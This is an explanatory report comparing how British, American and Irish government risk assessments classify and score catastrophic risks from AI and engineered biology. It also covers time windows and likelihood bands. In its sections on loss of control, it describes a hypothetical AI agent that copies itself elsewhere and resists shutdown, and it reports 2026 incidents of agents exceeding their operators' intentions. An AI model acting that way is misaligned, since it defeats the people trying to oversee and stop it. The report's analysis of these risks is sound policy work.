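# How government threat assessments treat catastrophic risks from emerging technologies

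## What government threat assessments are and how they define technological risk

A government threat assessment is an official judgement about which dangers a country faces, how likely they are and how much damage they could do. Officials use these assessments to decide what to stockpile, which emergency plans to write and where to direct intelligence work. Most of the dangers are old ones, such as floods, epidemics, wars and terrorist attacks. More recently, officials have also had to include new technologies that could in principle do harm on a global scale, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology (the deliberate design or alteration of organisms, including pathogens). Both are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm, and both are emerging technologies, meaning they are still developing so fast that nobody knows their uses and failures well.

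### Three kinds of document

Many governments carry out a national risk assessment, a structured comparison of the serious risks facing the country. The full version is often secret, and planners and the public instead get a risk register, a list of the assessed risks with scores. In Britain the classified document is the National Security Risk Assessment, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is its external version. It covers risks that may directly affect the UK and its interests, and is written for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary groups. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) adds detail on disease and other health emergencies.

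According to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology*, published with an earlier edition of the register, officials choose a representative range of risks rather than trying to list every one. For each, they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. These scenarios provide a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning, since hospitals would need extra beds in a pandemic whether the virus came from a market, a laboratory or an enemy.

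An intelligence threat assessment is a judgement by intelligence agencies about what adversaries and other actors may do. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, publishes one every year. The current edition, the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), is written for the President, the Cabinet, policymakers and the armed forces. Because these assessments start from actors, they tend to treat a technology as something that a rival state or a terrorist group has or wants.

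Congress required the third kind of assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. It must cover dangers to civilization as a whole, and its list of threats must include "even those that may have very low likelihood", which British officials discount. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asked RAND, a research organisation that runs a federally funded centre for DHS, to do the analysis. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) presents the results. The United States also has a national hazard assessment, led by FEMA, that is closer to the British register, but Willis and colleagues note that it is narrower because it deals with harm to the United States.

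### What Congress wrote

The definitions are now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security. A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An *existential risk* is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Congress set a lower bar for the threats that give rise to these risks. A threat qualifies if it may lead to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Because this definition doesn't mention a global scale, under a literal reading a technology that could take down one country's power grid for months is a global catastrophic threat, though it poses no global catastrophic risk.

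The extinction test, by contrast, is strict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work prompted much of the academic research on the subject, also counted as existential any outcome that would leave people alive but permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Under the American definition, a future in which people survive under AI systems they can never again correct would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The threshold for extinction is also disputed. Willis and colleagues mention research that puts it at fewer than 5,000 survivors, and they deal with the difficulty by considering damage to ecosystems, institutions and human well-being as well as deaths.

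Most of the threats the Act gives as examples are specific: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. The last example is a whole category, "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Congress did not define "emerging technologies" or mention AI or engineered biology in the phrase. The wording is still usefully broad, because it covers accidents as well as attacks. By including development, it also covers harm that begins in a laboratory or a training run, before anyone has sold or deployed the technology.

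The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator coordinate the assessment with senior officials from across the government, including the Justice Department and NASA. The first report was due within a year of 23 December 2022, with another due every ten years. Each report goes to four congressional committees. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to provide expert estimates of total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, and to do the same for the most worrying individual threats where this is "reasonably feasible and credible". The report must also forecast whether and why the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and explain what limits the Secretary's ability to assess it. While preparing the report, the Secretary must regularly consult experts on each class of threat, including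 emerging technologies.

This scheme is more modest than the one Senator Portman and three colleagues introduced in June 2022. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have required the President to set up an interagency committee within 90 days and send Congress a single assessment within a year. The version the Senate committee reported in December added the ten-year cycle but left the President in charge. The text that became law went through Congress separately. The Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October shows the Act as one subtitle of a much larger bill, and Congress passed it as part of the annual defence authorization act.

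Congress changed the Senate bill in several ways before it became law. It moved responsibility from the President to the Secretary and FEMA, and specified that the Secretary gains no new authority beyond coordinating the work. It removed the words "or destroy" from the definition of global catastrophic risk, and replaced extinction with critical infrastructure in the definition of threats. It also shortened the forecast of change from 30 years to 10 and dropped the requirement that the report be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

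The Senate bill gave the Director of National Intelligence a seat on the committee and asked for a review of intelligence collection and early warning. The final law dropped both, which may be the most consequential cut for technology, though a less visible one. The Secretary can still bring in the intelligence agencies under a catch-all clause, but the law does not name the officials best placed to know who is trying to misuse a technology. The phrase about emerging technologies stayed the same in every version.

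The Act refers to emerging technologies without specifying which ones, and the RAND assessment concentrates on AI and advances in synthetic biology, as one of its footnotes explains. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, wrote that Congress had asked for six areas of risk, with AI at the head of the list. The statute does not support this, although the RAND text can be read that way because in places it describes AI as one of the threats "covered in the act". DHS and FEMA had asked for a focus on AI when they commissioned the work, so the sponsors and researchers probably narrowed the scope between them. Officials preparing a later edition could choose other technologies without any change in the law.

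Willis and colleagues gave AI its own chapter and put synthetic biology under severe pandemics. This grouping makes sense for planning a response, because engineered and natural pathogens call for many of the same hospitals and vaccines, but it suits prevention less well. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase and little evidence with which to assess a pandemic from a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen, so one heading covers risks that analysts understand to very different degrees.

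Pielke describes the document as DHS's own assessment, but the document describes itself as analysis to inform FEMA's response to the Act and states that its results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy. Pielke dates its publication to about two weeks before 13 November 2024, some ten months after the statutory deadline.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

*Deliberate misuse* is the use of a technology to cause harm on purpose, as when a criminal gets an AI system to help attack a hospital's computers. An *accident* is unintended harm from developing or using a technology, as when a laboratory worker catches the virus she is studying and carries it home. *Loss of control* applies to AI and occurs when a system acts outside its developers' or users' control and they have no easy way to regain it. For example, an AI agent that maintains a company's servers might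 copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running after the staff try to shut it down.

Official categories are coarser than this. The website of the UK government's *National Risk Register* separates non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, from malicious threats by actors who seek to do harm. The American phrase divides threats into intentional and accidental. Neither scheme has a separate category for loss of control, which presumably counts as an accident if no human meant any harm. It fits poorly there because an AI system that has escaped its controls might work around the people trying to stop it, as an adversary would.

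Other cases also fall between accident and misuse. Researchers may deliberately make a pathogen spread more easily in order to study it, and the pathogen may then escape. Because the test is whether anyone intended the *harm*, this is an accident, even though the researchers made the organism on purpose. A leak from a state's weapons laboratory is harder to classify, because the state did intend to hurt people, though not the people harmed by the leak. An analyst could reasonably count it both as evidence about laboratory safety and as evidence that a weapons programme exists. Misuse can also turn into loss of control, as when a criminal launches an AI agent against one company and it spreads to others and stops responding to his commands. A firm that releases a product knowing its safeguards are weak intends no harm, but calling the resulting harm an "accident" understates the firm's recklessness.

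These distinctions matter in practice because analysts estimate the categories differently. For an accident, an analyst looks first for a base rate, or how often such an event has happened in a defined set of past cases. For misuse, the analyst asks who wants to do harm and how much *uplift* the technology gives them, or how far it raises their ability to carry out a harmful task. In the British system, the category also determines how far ahead analysts look.

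### How far ahead each document looks

| Document | Period | What the period applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI) | About one year, going by its yearly cycle | What adversaries and other actors may do |
| UK register (methodology of an earlier edition) | Two years | Malicious risks |
| UK register (methodology of an earlier edition) | Five years | Non-malicious risks |
| Assessment under the 2022 Act (Willis and colleagues) | 30 years; ten years for the trend | Global catastrophic and existential risk |

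For a hazard that does not change, the choice of period hardly matters, because anyone can convert the probability for one period exactly into the probability for another. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Willis and colleagues put the annual probability of a supervolcanic eruption at 6.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which comes to about 0.013% over two years and about 0.2% over 30 years.

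The conversion fails for a fast-moving technology because *p* changes each year. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 0.1% this year and doubles annually. The chance is 0.3% over two years and about 3.1% over five, ten times as much. With a steady hazard, the five-year chance would be only two and a half times the two-year chance. An analyst with a two-year window would correctly see a small risk over those two years. Under the British rules, an outbreak from an engineered pathogen is assessed over two years if an attacker releases it and over five if it leaks, so part of any difference between the two likelihoods would come from the different window lengths.

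Short assessment periods have advantages. Intentions change quickly, which is presumably why malicious risks are assessed over the shorter period, and over a year or two analysts can work from groups they know about and systems already in use. They can also correct a yearly assessment in the next edition. But short periods tend to leave too little time to prepare. If a countermeasure takes four years to build, a warning at most two years ahead comes too late. American intelligence analysts do look further ahead in a separate series, *Global Trends*. Willis and colleagues note that the 2021 report, which looked towards 2040, was the first in that series to describe existential risk.

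A thirty-year assessment can cover harm that builds up slowly. Planners distinguish an *acute risk*, a discrete event that needs an emergency response, from a *chronic risk*, a continuing problem that gradually weakens security, the economy or a way of life. Willis and colleagues count slow harm as potentially catastrophic. Their example is the gradual integration of AI into critical infrastructure, which could end in the collapse of civilization without any single dramatic event. Such a process would be hard to capture in a one-year assessment because little happens in any given year.

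But estimating risk over 30 years requires knowledge that nobody has. Most of the AI systems that will matter in that period do not exist yet, and RAND, which chose not to centre its assessment on probabilities, found the uncertainties about AI too large to determine with any confidence how much the risk will change even in the next decade. The law makes this worse in one respect. Congress cut the forecast of change to ten years but kept the 30-year total, so whoever supplies a total must make assumptions about the other twenty years but need not state them. British officials revise their register "at appropriate intervals", according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), but the American statute does not require the next catastrophic risk report until December 2033.

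## Which technologies reach the official lists

### How a risk gets onto the British register

The UK government says a risk qualifies for the British register if it would have a substantial effect on safety, security or critical systems at a national level. The Cabinet Office coordinates the work. Each time it updates the register and the classified assessment behind it, "risk owners" elsewhere in government, usually the departments that would lead the response, must supply evidence. Panels of experts from industry, local services, charities and universities challenge the results, partly to guard against groupthink.

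People outside government can only lobby for changes to the lists. In *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, Berry (2026) described a letter that she and three other MPs sent to the responsible minister and the chairs of two parliamentary committees. They wanted the register to include risks from Britain's lack of "digital sovereignty", meaning its dependence on technology it does not control. The edition published three months later added an entry called "digital resilience failure", but officials attributed the addition to the worldwide IT outage of July 2024.

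Officials often add a technological risk after something has gone wrong. The UK government explains in its guide to the National Risk Register that it added cyber attacks on water infrastructure to reflect reported attacks on the water sector. The 2026 edition contains 95 risks, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, a Cabinet Office press release, lists seven additions and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, on which Britain now relies less. Adding risks after incidents keeps the register close to the evidence, but it makes officials less likely to list a technology whose worst failures have not happened yet. They do make exceptions, such as "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. They rank it among the most significant risks, though in that case they can reason from past pandemics.

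General-purpose technologies are also hard to list because the entries in a register are events. Officials can describe a river flood that lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, or a pandemic in which half the population falls ill. They cannot describe "AI" in this way, because it could play a part in a fraud, a cyber attack, a hospital's computer failure or the design of a pathogen, and each of these would need different responders.

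MPs have met the same problem in regulation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs a specific task. Its list of gaps in British policy begins with the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

The register's cause-agnostic scenarios partly avoid the difficulty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the entry for a digital outage, which covers the loss of communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems, as well as widespread smartphone failure. Such an outage could come from an AI system or a faulty software update.

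### AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported in *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) that the government described AI's risks as "spanning chronic and acute" and gave more misinformation and a less competitive economy as examples. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that the register "barely mentioned" AI and called for a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the risk. Jones later became Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister and presented the 2026 edition to Parliament.

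The Cabinet Office left AI out of the 2023 list of risks because it excluded all chronic risks to make the register easier for emergency planners to use. It promised a separate process for those risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, replied that AI also has acute effects, since it could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. A reviewer in *UK risk register digest*, a summary in the trade magazine Professional Security, also regretted the omission and was disappointed that the word "cascading" appeared only twice in connection with linked failures, which matter for many of the risks.

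The promised process led to the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published on 8 July 2025, which covers 26 risks. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science chose the risks after consulting experts inside and outside government. They considered the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for systemic, long-lasting problems, so they reviewed the literature on each risk, used scenarios and workshops to explore how it might develop, and mapped which risks were most likely to interact.

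AI and engineering biology, the British term for engineered biology, are each among the 26. The technology theme also includes changing cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of global technology companies (close to what Berry and her colleagues were worried about) and end-to-end encryption. The officials listed encryption but published no analysis of it because they were still reviewing its effects.

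Officials have not committed to updating the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* regularly, though the minister at the time planned a new one before the end of the Parliament. That pace may suit a risk such as an ageing population, but it is slow for AI. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited government tests in which the length of cyber tasks leading AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would have become about seven times longer in the 14 months between the analysis and his statement.

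AI re-enters the register through the acute risks it makes worse. At every update, risk owners must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events and aggravate them. The official example is cyber attack, where AI can automate the launch of attacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. When the Cabinet Office announced new entries for attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, it cited the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI as background. But the guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, and none of the additions officials announced in July 2026 is for AI itself.

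For example, an exercise that officials wrote for businesses combines AI with two other chronic risks, changing cyber threats and skills shortages. In the scenario, criminals use AI to design better ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Firms try to hire more defenders, but there are too few qualified people, so many firms stay exposed. The event a firm has to plan for is still a ransomware attack, which AI makes worse.

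### Where the government keeps loss of control

The amplifier approach works less well when the AI system itself is the source of the risk. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office on 25 February but did not say whether it would. He said that officials keep all the risks under review and that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has its own AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

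The British government therefore has loss of control on an official list, but one department keeps that list, and emergency planners use a separate register. Jarvis did not say how likely DSIT thinks the scenarios are, or who would take charge if one happened.

In a second answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), then a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament on 5 March that the government was preparing for several possibilities, including "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". This fits awkwardly with calling AI a chronic risk, because chronic risks are gradual by definition. If DSIT is right to prepare for sudden change, AI belongs in both categories, as the 2023 register had already suggested.

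In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan told Parliament about several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, while carrying out assigned tasks, took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported cases. The incidents resemble acute risks more than chronic ones because each began at a particular time and called for a prompt response. However, an agent breaking into one company's computers falls far below the register's national threshold.

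Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has so far changed who is responsible for AI but not how the register treats it. On 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, similar to what Jones had asked for in 2023. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he also told MPs he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

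The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also promised a review of every department's cyber defences and work towards an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. It contained no plan to move AI or loss of control into the national register. Burnham nonetheless warned MPs of the danger, reading them a letter in which the AI Security Institute said, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

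The government has separately promised to prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the pledges came with no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

### Engineered biology under several headings

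British officials divide the risks from engineered biology among several entries. The guide lists a pandemic, an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, any of which could involve an engineered organism. The register has also carried an entry for the accidental release of a hazardous pathogen from a laboratory. The chronic analysis covers the slower effects of the technology's growth.

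The *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* for the year to July 2026 likewise separates accidental threats from deliberate ones. Officials write that the risk of accidental release exists whether the research is peaceful or hostile, and that it grows with the number of high-containment laboratories. They can therefore list laboratory accidents without first deciding whether anyone wants to misuse biology.

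This arrangement, like RAND's decision to put synthetic biology under pandemics, suits response better than prevention. The register doesn't show how much of the total danger comes from engineering, which a minister would want to know when choosing between monitoring wildlife and tightening laboratory rules.

Still, the register has an entry for accidents with biological technology but not for accidents with AI. A laboratory release is easy to record as an event because it has a place, an organism and a date. AI incidents now have some of these features too, since an investigator can often say which system acted, on whose computers and when. However, software can be in many places at once and can be harder to contain.

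### What American intelligence leaves out

American intelligence agencies also treat AI mostly as something that changes other threats. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Director of National Intelligence Gabbard (2026) presented the Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate's intelligence committee on 18 March. She called AI a "defining technology" and China the most capable competitor in it. She said AI will probably speed up cyber threats, could help in designing weapons, and has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. She similarly described quantum computing as an advantage for the countries that develop it first.

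Defense One, in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), found that AI was far more prominent in the written assessment than in those of 2024 and 2025, but was treated as something that shapes threats from states and terrorist groups rather than as a separate threat. It also reported a warning that developers need to engineer out the dangers of autonomous systems before armed forces deploy them widely.

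In August 2025, attackers used an AI tool in an extortion campaign against hospitals and governments. Defense One describes the campaign as run from China, but Gabbard, in her statement as delivered, attributed it only to "cyber actors". The difference matters in an assessment built around actors, because an attack by a criminal gang using a commercial tool would be evidence of wider access to the technology, while a Chinese operation would be evidence about a rival state.

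Accidents hardly feature. Gabbard said that humans must remain in control of how AI is used and of machines that may "autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which comes close to describing loss of control. She did not say how this might happen or how likely it was. She did not mention laboratory accidents or engineered biology, and biology came up only in remarks on chemical and biological weapons. This is partly because of the remit, since an accident at an American laboratory or AI company involves no adversary. Assessing such accidents on a catastrophic scale falls to the report that Congress required in 2022.

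Politics also affects which technologies are listed. Gabbard said that the assessment followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy, with threats to the homeland first. Defense One found no meaningful mention in it of AI's use in election interference or disinformation, subjects that had drawn much comment at the 2024 hearing. It also pointed out that the Trump administration and the Republican party had dismantled efforts to counter misinformation. Four months later the British government added interference in the democratic process to its register. AI could produce fake videos equally well in both countries, so a missing entry is weak evidence that officials have examined a risk and found it small.

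### The lists side by side

Ireland uses a broader category. The *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025) from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre names three systemic cyber risks: the geopolitical environment, "evolving technology" and the security of supply chains. The "evolving technology" heading avoids singling out a technology in advance and will not go out of date, but it leaves AI without a main heading of its own. The assessment covers only cyber security, so engineered biology is outside its scope.

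| Document | AI | Engineered biology |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register (2026) | Amplifier, chiefly of cyber attacks | Spread over entries for pandemics, attacks and laboratory release |
| UK chronic risks analysis (2025) | Separate entry | Separate entry |
| DSIT's AI risk register (as Jarvis described it) | Whole subject, including loss of control | Not its subject |
| US Annual Threat Assessment (as Gabbard presented it, 2026) | Amplifier of threats from states and criminals, with one remark on human control | Absent, apart from biological weapons |
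| US assessment under the 2022 Act (Willis and colleagues) | Separate chapter | Part of the chapter on severe pandemics |
| Ireland's cyber risk assessment (2025) | No main heading of its own; technology in general is a systemic risk | Outside its scope |

Official documents treat AI as a separate risk when they look decades ahead or deal only with AI, but those used to plan for the next few years treat it as something that amplifies other risks. Engineered biology has its own entry only in Britain's analysis of chronic risks. Elsewhere, officials classify it by the disease or weapon it might produce.

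### Whether AI should have its own entry

Officials who treat AI as an amplifier avoid counting the same harm twice. Suppose they put the chance of a serious cyber attack on the power grid at 4% over two years, and a quarter of that comes from attackers who depend on AI. A separate 1% entry for AI-enabled attacks would cover events already in the 4%, so adding the two would overstate the danger. But the register's entries already overlap a good deal. It lists the loss of water supplies separately from a cyber attack on water infrastructure, and an attack on data infrastructure separately from its disruption. Planners compare these entries and don't need to add them up, so the overlap does little harm.

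The other argument for the amplifier approach is that governments already have plans for the result. A cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 supports this argument. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, but the government responded much as it would have to any other attack. It took services offline as a precaution, kept payments going and began an investigation. Burnham said that the government had been prepared for such an attack, and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. A special plan for AI-assisted attacks would probably have added little.

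The amplifier approach does worst on visibility. The register groups likelihoods into wide bands, one of which runs from 1% to 5%. If AI doubled the chance of each of ten different attacks from 2% to 4%, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, but all ten entries would stay in the same band, so the register would not show the increase. The attacks might also happen at the same time. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A shared cause like AI is easy to miss when each owner assesses one entry. The register already has eight linked scenarios, and another one might deal with this better than a general entry for AI.

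One argument for a separate AI entry in the national register is that it would make someone responsible for the technology as a whole. Without one, the owners of the cyber crime, disease and disinformation risks each see only part of the problem. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Since then, DSIT has set up its own register, the AI minister has joined the Cabinet and the prime minister has decided to chair a committee on AI, none of which required an entry in the national register.

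Loss of control has the strongest case for a separate entry, because it would call for a different response from an ordinary cyber attack, in which responders look for an intruder and shut them out. If an AI agent kept running after its operators tried to stop it, responders might need to find copies in several countries, get technical help from the developer and decide who has the authority to switch off a data centre that hospitals also use. An official writing a reasonable worst-case scenario would have to specify how long this took and which services failed in the meantime. Local responders and infrastructure companies could then practise for that scenario, which they can't do with an entry in DSIT's register unless DSIT shares it with them.

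The objection to listing loss of control is that the scenario would rest on guesswork, because nobody has seen it happen on a national scale. Officials could start from the incidents of summer 2026, but they would have to scale them up a long way, and experts would disagree about whether the result was plausible. Officials have accepted a similar amount of guesswork for disease X, whose pathogen is unknown by definition. An entry for loss of control could cover only a single escaped system and the disruption of essential services, and the Cabinet Office could leave everything else about AI where it is now.

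## How a technology becomes a scored scenario

Once officials accept a risk for the British register, the department responsible for it writes a scenario and scores its impact and likelihood. The scores determine its position on the risk matrix, a five-by-five grid that lets planners compare a flood with a cyber attack. Both scores apply to the scenario rather than the technology behind it, so they depend heavily on which version of events the department chooses to describe.

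### Writing the scenario

A risk must first pass an entry test. In one edition of the classified assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally needed evidence that an event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, they could rely instead on credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable to it. At the time, officials looked two years ahead for every risk, and they may have changed the threshold since.

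This test is harder to meet for accidents than for attacks. A department can use intelligence to show that an attacker has the intent and capability to act, without estimating a probability. But if a technology has never failed badly, the department has no past failures to count, and a few years of safe operation cannot confirm or rule out a chance of serious failure as small as 1 in 100,000.

The department then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario. For a cyber attack on hospitals, it would decide how many hospitals lose their records, for how long, and whether the backups survive. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains that officials leave out highly unlikely versions of a scenario so that organisations can prepare in proportion to the danger.

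The expert panels then challenge the draft by adding missing information, pointing out uncertainties and helping to resolve inconsistencies between impact scores, but the department remains responsible for the assessment. The principles in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the Academy's review of the British method, include considering a range of scenarios and exploring how risks depend on one another.

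Officials can give one risk several scenarios, each with its own letter on the matrix, if the impacts or the necessary planning would differ substantially. Flooding has three, for coasts, rivers and surface water. But the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticises British plans for dealing with one emergency at a time rather than several that happen together or set each other off.

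### Scoring impact

Officials score each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Human welfare includes deaths, injuries, illness and the need for evacuation. Public behaviour includes outrage. The table gives examples of the 2025 edition's thresholds for deaths and economic cost.

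| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials then reduce the seven scores to one. In 2025 the UK government said that it combined them, while its guide to the 2026 edition says that the most severe consequences drive the result. For example, an engineered toxin that killed 3,000 people but barely affected power, water or the economy would get a middling score if officials averaged the seven, but the top score if they used the worst one.

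The scores mainly reflect harm inside Britain, even when the event happens abroad. That is reasonable for a document that British emergency planners use, but it makes the register a poor guide to global catastrophe. The international dimension covers effects such as damaged diplomatic relations, disrupted development and migration, but deaths in other countries do not count the way deaths in Britain do.

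Impact scores can also change a lot when the hazard has not. In January 2025, officials put the failure of water infrastructure in the lowest row of the matrix. In July 2026 they raised it to the highest, because further analysis had shown much more serious effects on essential services than they expected. Cyber attacks on infrastructure rose less, from "minor" in 2020 to "moderate" in 2023, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*. Engineers have run water networks for well over a century, yet officials misjudged the effects of losing one by four levels on a five-level scale. Their first score for the failure of a new technology could easily be as inaccurate.

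### Scoring likelihood

The likelihood score measures the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. A score of 1 means under 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25% and 5 means over 25%. The UK government explains that the top band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh intent, capability and vulnerability, then express the result in the standard terms British intelligence analysts use for probability. The lowest term, "remote chance", means anything up to 5%, which covers three of the register's five likelihood bands. An analyst who calls an attack with a new technology a remote chance might therefore mean 4% or 0.01%, so somebody has to supply a more precise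 figure before the attack can be placed on the matrix.

Officials also rate their confidence in both scores. They consider how good the evidence is, what assumptions they made and which outside events could change the scores. On the page for each risk, lines extend from the plotted dot to show the uncertainty. The main matrix has no such lines, so the score for a well-studied hazard can look the same as a guess.

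### The pandemic entry

In the 2026 edition, officials rate the impact of a future pandemic as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25% over five years. They assume that up to half the population has symptoms. *Pandemic*, an earlier online entry from the Cabinet Office, assumes that 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. With symptoms in half of a population of about 67 million, or 33.5 million people, this gives about 1.34 million hospital patients and about 840,000 deaths. The emergency in the scenario lasts at least nine months. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* repeats these totals from the 2025 register.

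Officials estimated these figures without assuming that people would change their behaviour or that government measures would reduce transmission. This gives planners a clear starting point, but people do stay at home during a deadly outbreak, so the death toll is not a forecast, even for a pathogen with exactly these properties.

The likelihood, like the death toll, depends on the scenario, so a percentage is hard to interpret without one. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that UKHSA puts the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment* also uses reasonable worst-case scenarios and looks five years ahead, so the different windows for attacks and accidents cannot explain the gap. One possible explanation is that UKHSA had a milder pandemic in mind. A pandemic of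 any severity is more likely than one that makes half the country ill.

Officials leave open whether the disease in the 2026 scenario is natural. Their guide refers only to an unknown pathogen, and the variations in the earlier entry differ by type of pathogen and route of transmission, not by origin.

The 5–25% figure probably does not cover pandemics of every origin. Professional Security describes a pandemic as a non-malicious risk, and biological attacks have their own entries, so the figure presumably excludes attacks. Laboratory accidents are harder to place. They also have a separate entry, but officials gave it only a limited impact in 2025, so its scenario cannot be a leak that starts a pandemic. Such a leak must be either included in the pandemic figure or missing from the matrix, and it is unclear which from the guide or the earlier entry. Experts chose a respiratory disease for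 the scenario by looking at pandemics since 1900, which provide little evidence about engineered pathogens.

Whether a pandemic starts in nature or in a laboratory hardly matters to a hospital planner, but it does to a minister choosing between wildlife monitoring and laboratory rules. Suppose the chance of a pandemic over five years is 10%, with nine percentage points coming from nature and one from laboratories. If the same money could either halve the laboratory risk through rules or cut the natural risk by a fiftieth through monitoring, the rules would remove 0.5 percentage points and the monitoring 0.18. The minister cannot make this comparison from a single score of 4. The score would also stay the same if riskier research tripled the laboratory risk, because the total would rise only to 12%.

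Planning by consequence can also fail if planners prepare for too narrow a range of consequences. Before 2023, officials based the pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza, assuming that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. After COVID-19, the Cabinet Office made the scenario more generic. An engineered pathogen could differ from influenza in more ways than the coronavirus did, and an attacker could release it in several cities at once or again after the first wave. Plans have to cover such cases if they are to work whatever the cause.

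### Two time windows on one axis

The matrix plots all risks on one likelihood axis, but officials assess attacks over two years and everything else over five. They chose the shorter window because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to the UK government guide. The 2025 register nevertheless recommends the shared scale for "like-for-like comparison".

An event with a constant 2% chance each year has a 4.0% chance of happening at least once in two years and a 9.6% chance in five, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If officials classify the event as malicious, they use the two-year figure and it scores 3. If they classify it as an accident, they use the five-year figure and it scores 4. A reader of the matrix would conclude that the accident was several times more likely, although the two are equally likely in any given year.

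The same formula gives the lowest steady yearly chance that puts an event in each band.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the window | Yearly chance needed for an attack | Yearly chance needed for an accident or natural hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.50% | 0.20% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
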